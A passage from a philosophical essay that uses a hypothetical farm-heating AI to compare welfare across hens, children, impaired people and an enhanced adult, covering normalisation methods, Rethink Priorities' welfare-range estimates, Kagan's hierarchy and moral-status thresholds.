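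Weintraub replied in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996) that Hausman had not shown the zero-one rule to be the only option. She added that if a theory of welfare must yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories fail too.

Another way to defend the preference theory is to ask whether people would prefer to live Ira's life with Ira's tastes or Jill's life with Jill's. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences. Hausman objects that it is unclear whose answer should count. A bystander might prefer to be Jill because she is nobler, even though she is worse off. A bystander who prefers to be Ira because Ira is better off has already made the comparison by some other means. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find extended preferences easier to make sense of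 than critics suppose, but don't think they rescue the theory. Extended preferences would help even less with comparisons involving hens. Browning points out that anyone who tries to imagine being a lungfish will mostly discover their own preferences.

If welfare depends on how experiences feel, as many people who care about animals believe, ranges could easily be unequal, because some animals may have only faint highs and lows. In an online discussion of Hausman's paper, one reader objects that equal ranges would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. That reply answers the objection about bacteria, but equal ranges would still give an insect with dim feelings the same range as a person.

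Višak (2022) defends equal ranges, arguing that species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities. On this view, a hen living as well as a hen can would be as well off as a person living as well as a person can. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of Višak's book, Faria (2024) calls the opposing and more common position the Difference View. Višak's position would also settle the enhanced adult's case, since greater abilities would not bring a greater capacity for welfare.

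### Equalising the spread

The zero-one rule uses only each being's best and worst options to set the scale. Suppose there are 100 possible plans. Ana gives half of them 10 points and the other half 0. Ben gives one plan 10, one plan 0 and the other 98 very close to 5. Their ranges are the same, but if two plans are picked at random, Ana often has 10 points at stake and Ben almost never has more than a fraction of a point, so Ana will get her way nearly every time they disagree.

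Variance normalisation corrects for this by dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. Ana's standard deviation is 5 and Ben's is about 0.7, so each of Ben's points counts about seven times as much as one of Ana's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends this method as the best way to give everyone "equal say". The paper mostly discusses a person undecided between moral theories, but the mathematics is the same. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. If she puts the two theories on scales of equal range, she is forbidden to lie to a murderer to save her family.

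On the farm, variance normalisation gives 2.3 for the laboratory, 20.3 for the house and 45.8 for the barn, almost the same proportions as the zero-one rule. With only three plans, the standard deviation is always between 41% and 47% of the range, so the two methods can't differ much.

The argument for variance normalisation is not conclusive. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes work done with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, says that "in a certain sense" the search for a principled method failed.

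Whether either method is suitable depends on the designer's purpose. *Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes the claim that people's ranges are equal from the claim that it is fair to treat them as equal. Normalising could also be a way to reach an agreement when there is no fact about whose range is larger. Fairness is a reason to divide influence evenly, but it is not evidence of how much anyone gains. If the laboratory is really worth 30 points to the enhanced adult, recording it as 1 gives the AI a false welfare figure, even if there are good reasons to limit that adult's influence.

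### Estimating each species' range

Researchers can also try to find out how much ranges differ. The most detailed attempt is the Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led at the research organisation Rethink Priorities from 2021 to 2023. Fischer edited the resulting book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024).

The project assumes hedonism, the theory that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A species' welfare range is then the distance between its most intense pleasure and its most intense pain. Rethink Priorities illustrates how to use these ranges with the example of caged hens. Suppose a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. If a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, its welfare is −2.5. If moving to a cage-free barn brings its welfare halfway to zero, the hen gains 1.25 points, which is 2.5% of the distance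 between a neutral human life and one in full health. The result depends on where zero lies. If a hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1, its range would still be 10 points, but the same improvement would be worth 2.25 points.

Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the project looked for traits that might correlate with it. It began with theories that the function of feelings is to mark things as good or bad, help an animal choose between very different options, or help it learn. On each theory, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might also have more intense feelings. The researchers listed more than 90 traits, including parental care, a self-concept, and reversal learning (the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward). Specialists then searched the scientific literature for evidence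 of each trait in 11 farmed species.

In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy explains how the team turned this evidence into numbers. A verdict of "likely yes" meant a 75% to 100% chance that the species has the trait, "lean yes" meant 50% to 75%, and the two negative verdicts covered chances below 50%. "Unknown" counted as zero. A computer then simulated each species 10,000 times, assigning traits at random according to these chances. Traits the researchers were confident about counted five times as much as the others.

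The simplest model adds up an animal's traits and divides by the human total, assuming humans have them all. If two traits count 5 points each and eight count 1 each, humans score 18. An animal with one of the 5-point traits and six of the others scores 11, for a range of 0.61. Another model cubes the totals before dividing, which gives the same animal 0.23. A third divides traits linked to pleasure and pain by traits linked to thinking, because animals that can't reason about their feelings may feel them more intensely. This model can give an animal a wider range than a human. The team gave eight such models equal weight and added a ninth based on the number of neurons.

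Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which may mean that they experience more in each second. The researchers put the chance that this matters for welfare at 28% and adjusted the ranges accordingly. They then multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient. The median probability was 0.90 for chickens and 0.33 for salmon. The salmon figure is low partly because earlier work hadn't covered salmon, so the researchers started from its estimate for crabs.

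Rethink Priorities published these estimates in January 2023, with the human range set at 1. In the team's simulations, 90% of the values fell between the low and high figures.

| Species | Median | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
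| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens compares the intensity of experiences at a single moment, after allowing for doubt about sentience, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. To compare whole lives, one would also have to multiply by their length. An animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years instead of 80 has a sixteenth of a human's capacity over its lifetime. Lifespan doesn't matter on the farm because the choice there is about who is warm this winter.

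The researchers call the numbers placeholders but are more confident in some broad conclusions. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they think it 65% likely that pigs, chickens, carp and salmon have ranges within a factor of ten of the human range. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, still argues that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. The 2024 book keeps the basic method but bases its tentative estimates on three models. One gives all sentient animals equal ranges (10% weight), one uses features of the nervous system (30%), and one adds up traits (60%). The new figures are much higher for some small animals, such as shrimp.

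To apply the 2023 estimates to the farm, let one point be a hundredth of an ordinary human's range, and suppose that a warm barn improves each hen's welfare by 6% of the hen's own range. With the median range of 0.332, each hen gains about 2 points, as in the original table, and the barn beats the house by 53 to 43. With the high figure the barn gets 117, and with the low one it gets 13. The barn wins only if a hen's range is above 0.25, so the estimates favour heating it but leave a real chance that this is a mistake. (They already include the probability of sentience, so the AI must not multiply by it again.)

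An AI that maximises the expected total should use the mean, not the median. In Duffy's results, the two are nearly identical for chickens, at 0.326 and 0.327. For shrimp, the mean is 0.19 and the median is 0.029, because a small chance of a very wide range raises the mean. In decisions about shrimp farming, the choice between mean and median could matter more than any biological finding.

### Objections to counting traits

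Critics question both the choice of traits and how they are combined. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* argues that adding up traits is arbitrary. If some traits multiply each other's effects, the estimates would change enormously. Fischer replied in June 2026, agreeing with the limitations it raises and saying the team had flagged several from the start. Nobody can test which formula is right, because there is no independent measure of welfare ranges. The best defence is that using several formulas at least makes the disagreement visible.

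Scoring traits as present or absent also loses a lot of information. Humans and hens both care for their young, for example, but not in the same way. Rethink Priorities answers that in most cases the literature has no method for scoring degrees, and that inventing one would probably build in a bias towards humans. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* proposes using expert panels to weight the traits, and scoring the quality of the evidence for each one. This would make the judgements more systematic, though the experts couldn't check their weights against a known answer either.

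Gaps in the research can make the estimates too low or too high. Counting unknown traits as absent lowers the scores of animals that few people have studied. But Rethink Priorities found that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, which may make the scores too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that a discount of 25% to 50% might be reasonable but rejects one of 90%. On the farm, even a 25% discount lowers a hen's range from 0.332 to 0.249, just below the 0.25 needed to justify heating the barn, so the AI heats the house instead.

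The estimates can also look wrong. The researchers find it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to change it and because the plausible values for the two animals overlap. That seems right, because if researchers corrected every surprising figure, the estimates would only repeat what people already believed about animals.

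### Counting neurons

A simpler method divides the number of neurons in an animal's brain by the number in a human's. Since brains produce experience, a brain with more neurons might produce more of it. In Duffy's figures, the ratio is 0.0054 for pigs, 0.0024 for chickens and 0.00016 for carp. With a range of 0.0024, the 20 hens together would gain only about 0.3 points from a warm barn.

Nobody knows how intensity of feeling depends on the number of neurons. Men have on average roughly a sixth more neurons in the cerebral cortex than women, but nobody concludes that men's pains are a sixth worse. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, so a defender of neuron counts could include only the neurons in areas that produce feelings. But that requires knowing which areas those are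 in a hen, whose brain is organised differently. Browning's objection also applies, because comparing species this way assumes that the link between neurons and capacity for welfare is the same in all of them.

*Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* shows how much the results depend on this link by raising the neuron ratio to a power between 0 and 2. A power of 0 gives all animals the same range as humans, and 1 gives the plain neuron count. A power of 0.188 gives results close to those in Fischer's book, including about 0.32 for chickens. No experiment has yet measured the power, and the farm's barn wins only if the power is below about 0.23.

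Rethink Priorities is sceptical of neuron counts and describes the weight it gives them as a compromise with people who take them more seriously. According to Duffy, removing neuron counts raises the median for chickens only from 0.327 to 0.368, but raises the low figure from 0.002 to 0.086. So the lowest figures in the table come almost entirely from the neuron model.

### If welfare is more than feeling

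If welfare includes goods such as friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure, the estimates may be too high for animals. Humans have a much greater variety of experiences than hens, but on a hedonist view variety adds to welfare only if it makes experiences more intense.

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* replies that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on almost any theory, so a different theory would probably change the differences between species by less than a factor of ten. The later post with the estimates puts the likely reduction in animals' welfare ranges at about two thirds. A reduction of that size is unlikely to change a charity's choice between projects whose benefits differ a hundredfold. On the farm, however, cutting a hen's range by two thirds lowers the barn's total from 53 to about 26, so the heat goes to the house instead.

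However, if much of human welfare consists of friendship and knowledge, the humans' gains should be measured again along with the range. Warmth mostly affects how a being feels, so a warm house may then improve a smaller share of their welfare.

### Beings at the top of the scale

The same methods must also work for beings that may feel more than ordinary humans. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. An AI that maximised total welfare would give such a being everything. On the farm, the AI would heat the laboratory if the enhanced adult gained more than 47 points from it instead of 30. If the gains stayed the same, it would do so every winter while the other 29 residents stayed cold.

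Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, so our reaction to the example is poor evidence. That is a reasonable answer to the extreme case, but the farm's version only requires an adult who gains 12 times as much from a warm laboratory as another does from a warm house. This is easy enough to imagine, and many people would still object to leaving everyone else cold.

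In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that there could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being. Conscious software might be one example. It could feel more intense pleasure than humans. Even if it didn't, it might qualify because it runs thousands of times faster and so has more experience in each hour, needs far less energy to live well, or can copy itself using few resources. A welfare range covers only the intensity of feeling, so two beings with the same range could still gain very different amounts of well-being from the same resources.

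Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that the conflict may be less severe than it looks. Suppose super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of a vastly richer world's resources and humans received 0.01%. Total welfare would be almost as high as if the super-beneficiaries had everything, and humans could still be far wealthier than they are now. This division works only when resources are abundant. The farm can afford to heat only one building, so 0.01% of its budget would be too little to keep anyone warm.

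Equalising ranges removes the monster's advantage, since its best state scores 1 like everyone else's. But the designer must either assume that a being that feels a thousand times as much counts as feeling the same, or decide to ignore the difference. The trait method can't deal with the problem, because humans already have every trait on the list. An enhanced adult would score the same as an ordinary human, however intense the enhanced adult's experiences were.

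That leaves direct evidence, such as what the enhanced adult reports and how that adult's brain and body respond. As with Paddy, a strong response could reflect strong feelings or just a more expressive individual. But the enhanced adult, unlike Paddy, would know that a higher score could win the heating budget, so the AI should ask for signs that are hard to fake before accepting a figure like 30.

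Even if the AI accepts that figure, it has learned only that the enhanced adult gains a lot, not that the adult's gains count for more. Suppose the enhanced adult and a child have equally painful headaches that will last equally long, and there is only one painkiller. The adult's wider welfare range gives the adult no priority, because the pains are the same size. The adult would have priority only if moral status multiplied the value of the relief. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with that kind of status a super-patient, as distinct from a super-beneficiary. In the farm's sum, a gain of 30 with a weight of 1 counts the same as a gain of 3 with a weight of 10, but new evidence about the adult's experiences could only correct the gain, not the weight.

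## Equal weight or weight by capacity: animals, children and impaired people

A warm barn is worth 2 points to a hen and 2 to a child on the farm's common scale. The AI still has to decide whether these gains count equally. Unitarians think they do, while defenders of hierarchy think the child's gain counts for more.

### Equal consideration of interests

The best-known argument for equal weight is Singer's. The principle of equal consideration of interests requires anyone choosing an action to count the interests of every being it affects, each "given the same weight as the like interests of any other being" (quoted in TheCollector's *What is Peter Singer's Principle of Equal Consideration?*). Singer (1989), in *All Animals are Equal*, begins with the campaigns against racial and sexual discrimination. People differ in intelligence, strength and almost everything else, so their equality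 can't depend on their being alike. Singer bases equality on giving like interests equal weight, and argues in *Equality for Animals?* that anyone who accepts this rule among humans has no good reason to limit it to humans.

The principle permits very unequal treatment, because beings have different interests. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, gives the example of a child, who has an interest in learning arithmetic, and a rat, which does not. A unitarian can therefore build a school for the farm's children and nothing similar for the hens. They can also save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, since the person usually has far more to lose.

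When the interests really are alike, the principle of equal consideration is much more demanding. Arneson notes that if we must give either a child a toothache or a young rat a slightly worse one, the principle favours sparing the rat. Most people would reject this, though Singer doesn't regard common sense as a reliable guide. Arneson also points out that if the highest intellectual achievements make a life go much better than anything else does, a genius has more at stake than an ordinary person, so equal consideration will often favour the genius.

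### The hierarchical view

The philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects equal weighting in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of the book, Kagan starts from the ideas that the features that make a being matter morally, such as its capacities for feeling and for acting on preferences, come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. On this view, the same benefit matters less morally when it goes to a hen than when it goes to a person.

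Kagan doesn't use this to defend how people treat animals now, which he calls a "moral horror of unspeakable proportions". An early reply to Singer, *Some animals are more equal than others*, takes a similar position. It rejects equal consideration but accepts that factory farming has to change a great deal.

Kagan expects no more than about six levels of status. His tentative list puts persons at the top, followed by great apes and dolphins, then dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits and cows, then most birds, fish and reptiles, and finally insects and spiders. He doesn't assign weights to these levels, but the choice of weights can decide the outcome. On the farm, the barn's score of 13 + 40w is higher than the house's 43 only if w, the weight of a hen, is above 0.75. Suppose persons have a weight of 1 and the weight drops by one sixth of that at each level. Hens, on the fifth level, then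 have a weight of one third, the barn scores about 26, and the AI heats the house.

The number of hens matters as much as their weight. With N hens the barn scores 13 + 2Nw, so it wins if w is above 15/N. At a weight of one third, 46 hens are enough. If the same heating served a barn of 1,000 hens, a weight of 0.02 would be enough, so even weights that strongly favor humans give them little protection against very large groups. Doubt about sentience raises the weight needed. With 20 hens, if the AI is only 90% sure that hens feel anything, w has to be above 0.83.

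### Equal pains in unequal beings

One reason to accept a low w is that it seems to match people's judgements. Kagan imagines a person and a mouse with equally painful toothaches and thinks it more important to help the person. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees but gives a different explanation, which is that a toothache also stops a person from working, learning and enjoying their friends' company. To remove these other effects, Lloyd imagines a person strolling aimlessly and a dog who each stub a toe. The pains are equally bad, unexpected and immediately forgotten, and Lloyd doesn't think the person's pain matters more.

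Brouwer and van der Deijl make the same point with a case in which a villain forces someone to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it. The human's ability to appreciate fine art does not seem relevant to this choice. People who still favour the human may do so because they empathise more easily with beings like themselves.

A defender of hierarchy can reply that status matters little when harms are tiny and a lot when they are serious. Lloyd allows that this view is consistent. The view wouldn't do much to justify heating the house, though, because each hen's gain is small and the view hardly discounts small gains.

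Kagan could say that status reflects agency as well as feeling. He defines agency broadly, as having preferences and acting on them, and thinks even a robot without feelings could matter morally if it had enough agency. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that if preferences are only patterns of behaviour, a thermostat has them too. If preferences matter only when a being experiences wanting something, then sentience makes a being count, and Kagan needs a further reason why more sophisticated agency should multiply the value of a pain or pleasure.

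Many people's intuitions about hierarchy concern rights more than the value of outcomes. Lloyd mentions the common view that nobody may kill one healthy person to give their organs to five others, though it may be permissible to do this with rabbits. That view doesn't settle how to weigh comforts. An AI could refuse to kill a human for the sake of any number of hens and still give a warm night the same weight for a hen as for a human.

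### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns how welfare is spread between beings. Many people think it matters who gets a benefit as well as how large it is. Egalitarians want smaller gaps between the well off and the badly off, prioritarians give extra value to helping those who are worse off, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and desertists want welfare to match what people deserve. Brouwer and van der Deijl set out the argument in seven steps:

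1. Many animals, even those with fairly good lives, have much lower welfare than humans.
2. If unitarianism and any of these four principles are true, this gap is a serious moral concern.
3. If it is a serious moral concern, humans must put a great deal of effort and money into improving animals' lives.
4. That is deeply implausible.
5. So either unitarianism is false or all four principles are.
6. The principles are not all false.
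7. So unitarianism is false.

Kagan says that if the principles applied to animals at full strength, people would have to do things like leave out expensive cheese for mice. He thinks they apply to animals in a weaker form. For example, a mouse needs much less than a person to have enough.

Brouwer and van der Deijl reject the third step. They compare spending $10 on a malaria net for a person with spending it on cheese for a mouse. Suppose the net raises the person's welfare from 16 to 25 and the cheese raises the mouse's from 4 to 5. A prioritarian might value welfare by its square root, which makes gains at low levels worth more. The net then adds 1 and the cheese about 0.24, so the person comes first even though the mouse is worse off. People also know little about how to improve the lives of mice, and nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. Brouwer and van der Deijl concede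 that this reply may not work against sufficientarianism.

Kagan can answer that the gap itself is not unjust, however easy or hard it would be to close. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, reads the argument this way and tests it on beings with equal capacities. The elves of fantasy stories have minds like ours but live for centuries. On Kagan's view they have about the same status as humans, so most of his principles imply that society should strongly favour the short-lived humans, though few readers of these stories think it should. Real animals raise the same problem, since Greenland sharks live for 300 to 500 years and mice for one or two.

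Crummett's explanation is that people care much less about natural inequalities than about those someone has caused. If they are right to do so, the gap between humans and mice is no problem for unitarians either, and if they are wrong, Kagan shouldn't rely on the same intuition about mice. Either way, this distinction doesn't excuse the farm's owner, because people built the cold barn and put the hens in it.

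Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, questions the fourth step, that such large sacrifices are implausible. An emperor in ancient China would have found it absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people, but we don't take that as evidence that he was entitled to keep it. Humans have even more power over animals than he had over his subjects, and animals can't petition or revolt to change our minds. Our sense that the sacrifices are absurd is therefore weak evidence against them, though, as Ouyang accepts, this doesn't show that humans must give up most of what they have.

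The argument is also weaker against equal weighting on the farm than it might seem. The plain sum contains no principle of distribution, so a designer who uses it can accept the first five steps, reject the sixth and still give the hens a weight of 1.

### The argument from species overlap

Capacity weighting has the awkward consequence that infants and some adults with severe impairments count for less than other humans. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed two centuries ago that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant, and some adults with severe impairments have no greater cognitive capacities than some animals. If these humans should count equally, something other than their present capacities must explain why.

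Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* calls the older name misleading and prefers the one in its title. The argument itself doesn't show whether to give animals more weight or impaired people less, though almost everyone who uses it wants to give animals more.

Suppose the AI on the farm gives the children and the impaired adult the same weight w as the hens. This assumption is extreme, but it shows what happens when a designer discounts for capacity and makes no exception for humans. The laboratory still scores 36, the house scores 28 + 15w, and the barn scores 6 + 47w.

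| Weight of the hens, children and impaired adult | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Above 0.69 | Barn |
| Between 0.53 and 0.69 | House |
| Below 0.53 | Laboratory |

At a weight of 0.5, a discount meant for the hens also leaves the children without heat, which goes to the enhanced adult instead.

Lloyd describes the result as a dilemma for everyone who ranks humans above animals. If they base the ranking on actual capacities, they lower the status of some impaired people. If they base it on something else, that basis may have so little to do with what the person is like that it is hard to see why it matters.

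### Species membership and potential

Most people, when they consider other intelligent species, don't believe that being human is what counts, even though that view is the simplest way to protect all humans. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* reports Kagan's example of Superman, who comes from another planet, though nobody regards him as less important for that reason. Arneson imagines aliens that look like green slime but reason as we do, and thinks we would owe them the same respect.

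A more careful version gives each being the status that suits a typical member of its species. Lloyd answers with a thought experiment in which gene editing splits humanity into two groups, A and B, that can't interbreed. By coincidence, every child in the next generation of group A has a severe cognitive impairment, while only a few in group B do. A typical A-human is now impaired, so an impaired A-human would have a lower status than an equally impaired B-human. It seems wrong for a person's status to depend on how many others share their condition.

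An appeal to potential works better for children. The farm's children will probably grow into ordinary adults, and the hens won't. But the potential to have a status doesn't usually confer it. A future voter, for example, can't vote yet. The argument also doesn't cover the impaired adult if his condition is permanent.

Potential personhood might even extend to animals. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, imagines a genetic treatment that gradually improves a dog's brain until, after several years, the dog is a person. Every dog would then be a potential person. One could object that a child's potential comes from within while the dog's comes from the treatment, but McMahan thinks the difference is only one of degree, since children also need plenty of outside help.

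### What a being could have been

In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) suggests that modal personhood raises a being's moral status. He uses "person" to mean a being that is self-aware and at least minimally rational, and a modal person is one that could have been a person. For example, someone whose brain was damaged in a car accident would be a person today if the accident hadn't happened. Kagan thinks this gives them a higher status than an animal with the same capacities. He argues that most people who favour humans hold this view without realising it, though he isn't confident that anyone can fully defend it.

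Modal personhood comes in degrees, depending on how different the world would have to be for the individual to have been a person. An impaired person might have needed only one different gene or an easier birth. A dog would have needed extensive genetic changes, so it is at best a very weak modal person. The theory also avoids the problem of the A-humans, who could all have been persons if the mutation hadn't occurred.

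McMahan doubts that modal personhood, the status of someone who could have been a person, covers as many people as Kagan hopes. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so if someone's brain lacked the basis for personhood before they became conscious, that mind could never have been a person's mind. A different gene would have produced somebody else. On this account, most people with severe impairments from birth aren't modal persons, and they would lose the protection that the theory was supposed to give them.

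Kagan's 2016 definition also left out beings that can still become persons. On its own, the definition could rank an infant born without most of its brain above a healthy newborn, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. Kagan's book avoids this by letting the potential to become a person also raise a being's status. But then a foetus shortly before birth, which is close to becoming a person, may outrank a severely impaired adult who will never become one.

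Even if these problems can be solved, it is unclear why an unrealised possibility should make a person's pain matter more. The accident victim has suffered a terrible loss, which may be a reason to compensate them. But an AI could count that loss when it works out how badly off they are, without multiplying the value of everything else that happens to them.

### Special relationships

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the search for a capacity that qualifies someone for moral standing. Parents treat a child as one of the family without first testing its intelligence. For Kittay, disabled people's standing comes from such relationships, and everyone is "some mother's child". Her account is a much better description of how people come to value one another than a list of capacities is.

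But relationships overlap between species too, as *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* points out. Some people have nobody who cares about them, and many dogs have devoted families. Kittay can answer that even an abandoned person was once somebody's child. But hens have mothers too, so Kittay would have to specify a human mother, and having a human mother is hard to distinguish from species membership.

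Relationships also give different people different reasons. A mother may put her own daughter first, but it doesn't follow that a stranger should, and an AI acting for all thirty residents is more like the stranger. It can still count the relationship in the sum. If the other residents would be miserable knowing that the impaired adult was cold, that misery is their own loss and belongs in their rows of the table.

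### Interests in the future

McMahan explains many of the differences between adults, infants and animals without giving anyone's interests a lower weight. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that a being's stake in its own future depends on how much good that future contains and how strongly the being is connected to its future self by memories, plans, lasting desires and a continuing character. He calls this stake a time-relative interest because it changes as these connections grow or fade.

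Suppose a newborn has 80 good years ahead but a connection to them of only 0.1, while a 30-year-old has 50 years ahead and a connection of 0.9. Multiplying the two gives the newborn an interest in staying alive of 8 and the adult one of 45. (The figures are invented, and nobody has a precise way to measure such connections.) Death is therefore worse for the adult, even though the newborn loses more years. A hen has a short future and a weak connection to it, so its interest is much smaller still.

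A cold hen suffers tonight no matter how little it knows about tomorrow, so time-relative interests give the AI almost no reason to discount the hens' comfort or the children's. Time-relative interests would matter much more if the cold were likely to kill someone.

They also do not make it acceptable to neglect an infant's health. McMahan counts interests that a being will have later, and if poor treatment now will leave the infant with damaged lungs at 40, the 40-year-old will have a strong interest in breathing well. If the infant dies, there will be no later adult to have that interest.

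Many people find it hard to accept the account's implication that an infant has much less at stake in living than an adult does. The overlap argument also still applies to death, because a person with few psychological connections over time has a weak interest in the future, just as an animal with similar capacities does. But the account is consistent with Singer's principle, since it changes the size of the interest without changing its weight.

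### Equality above a line

Most people want a rule that ranks humans above animals while treating humans as equals. The usual way to get both is a threshold. McMahan himself holds that killing a being above a certain level of psychological capacity is worse than killing one below it.

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its standard form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people deserve equal justice because they can form a view of what is good in life and have a sense of justice. These abilities vary, but Rawls called having enough of them a range property, which a being either has or lacks. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who also defends this approach, gives the example of being in New Jersey. Princeton is well inside the state and Hoboken is on its edge, but both are equally in New Jersey.

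This shows that a range property is possible, but not why it should determine anyone's status. Arneson compares it to a society that gives first-class citizenship to everybody over six feet tall. If height matters so much, it is unclear why someone seven feet tall should not rank above someone just over six. Rawls also never says where the line is. Replacing it with an uncertain zone between persons and others doesn't help, because someone must still explain where the zone begins and why differences beyond it don't count. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, describes a similar objection from the philosopher Stan Husi, that losing a little ability at the line changes a being's status enormously, whereas gaining the same amount changes nothing.

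A property that doesn't come in degrees would avoid the problem. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings with desires about which of their desires should move them to act, such as a smoker's wish not to give in to a craving. In reply, Arneson imagines a deer in heat that briefly wishes its desire to graze would stop. The deer has the property but doesn't seem to matter more than other deer.

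Ian Carter, another political philosopher, gives a reason for ignoring differences above the line. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, he describes a kind of respect in which we refuse to act on judgements of people's basic abilities as agents. Once a person is clearly competent, it is insulting to keep checking how competent. An AI needs to estimate how reliably each adult chooses in order to interpret their choices, but it could follow this rule by never using the estimate to set their weight. The rule doesn't help decide who should be above the line, because that decision requires looking at a being's abilities.

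Christiano (2014) considers treating differences above the line like differences in natural talent. These differences would then call for some redistribution but wouldn't lower anybody's status. Christiano leans towards this view but doesn't find it entirely satisfactory.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) concludes that nobody can defend the popular view that people are equals and also rank far above animals. Any exact threshold for moral status is arbitrary, so crossing it should make only a moderate difference. If hens count for far less than people, that must be mostly because they are far below the threshold. But if distance matters that much below the threshold, it should also matter above it, and then people are not equals. The paper rejects the claim that people rank far above animals. Someone more certain of human superiority could reject human equality instead,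 but few people would.

Kagan tries to keep both with an argument from human limitations. People can't remember dozens of levels of status or assess everyone they meet, so the best rules for them contain only a few broad levels, and all ordinary adults fall into one. Ouyang objects that a cleverer species could handle more. In her example, aliens who can distinguish 100,000 levels give Peter a status of 1.1 and Luka a status of 1. Only one of them can be saved, and Luka has slightly more to lose, 1.05 against Peter's 1. The aliens multiply status by loss, so their rules favour Peter by 1.1 to 1.05. Human rules favour Luka because they give both the same status. On Kagan's view both sets of rules are literally true. An AI that could measure everyone's abilities precisely would be in the aliens' position, so Kagan's argument does little to guarantee equality if such an AI does the weighing.

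### Those below the line

A threshold protects those above it but doesn't settle how to treat everyone else. Rawls puts infants above the threshold because they have the capacity for moral personality, even if undeveloped. He admits that people who permanently lack this capacity are a problem for his theory, and he leaves animals outside justice, though he thinks cruelty to them is wrong. Status could instead vary by degree below the threshold and stay constant above it. The farm's children and impaired adult could then have a lower weight than the other adults, and the results in the table above would apply to them again.

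*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes a merely vague threshold from an arbitrary one. A designer can deal with vagueness by being cautious and treating a borderline being as if it were above the threshold. Caution isn't enough when the threshold is arbitrary, and the theory itself has to change. McMahan, for example, gives borderline beings an intermediate status.

Kagan thinks the best rules might give all but the most severely impaired people the same status as everyone else, because we are bad at judging who falls just short of being a person. The dementia study described earlier supports his caution, since most of its participants could do more than their diagnosis might suggest.

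But the same reasoning applies to hens. Kagan warns that most people, left to judge for themselves, would place animals far too low because they underestimate what animals can think and feel. A designer who rounds impaired people up to allow for such mistakes should consider doing the same for hens. On the farm, raising the hens' weight from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the barn's score from 37 to 45, and the AI would heat the barn instead of the house.

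## Whether enhanced humans should count for more

A designer who gives hens a low weight because their minds are simple also has to decide how to weight the enhanced adult, whose abilities exceed an ordinary adult's. The same reasoning seems to give the enhanced adult a weight above 1. This is the symmetry problem, and it puts ordinary humans in the usual position of hens, counting for less because their minds are simpler.

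Suppose each hen has a weight of 0.3, so that the barn scores 25, and let e be the enhanced adult's weight. The laboratory then scores 6 + 30e and the house scores 39 + 4e. The laboratory wins if 26e is greater than 33, or e is above about 1.27. One person then gets the whole heating budget, and the nine humans who would have gained most from a warm house stay cold.

A weight of 1.27 isn't very high. In the earlier example, status dropped by a sixth of a person's weight at each of Kagan's levels. One level above persons would make e 1.17, which leaves the heat in the house, but two levels would make it 1.33, which moves the heat to the laboratory. If the enhanced adult is as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above hens, e is 1.7 measured by differences and 3.3 measured by ratios. Discounting the hens also makes it easier for the enhanced adult to get the heat. If the hens counted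 in full, the barn would score 53 and e would have to be above 1.57.

### Personhood as a threshold

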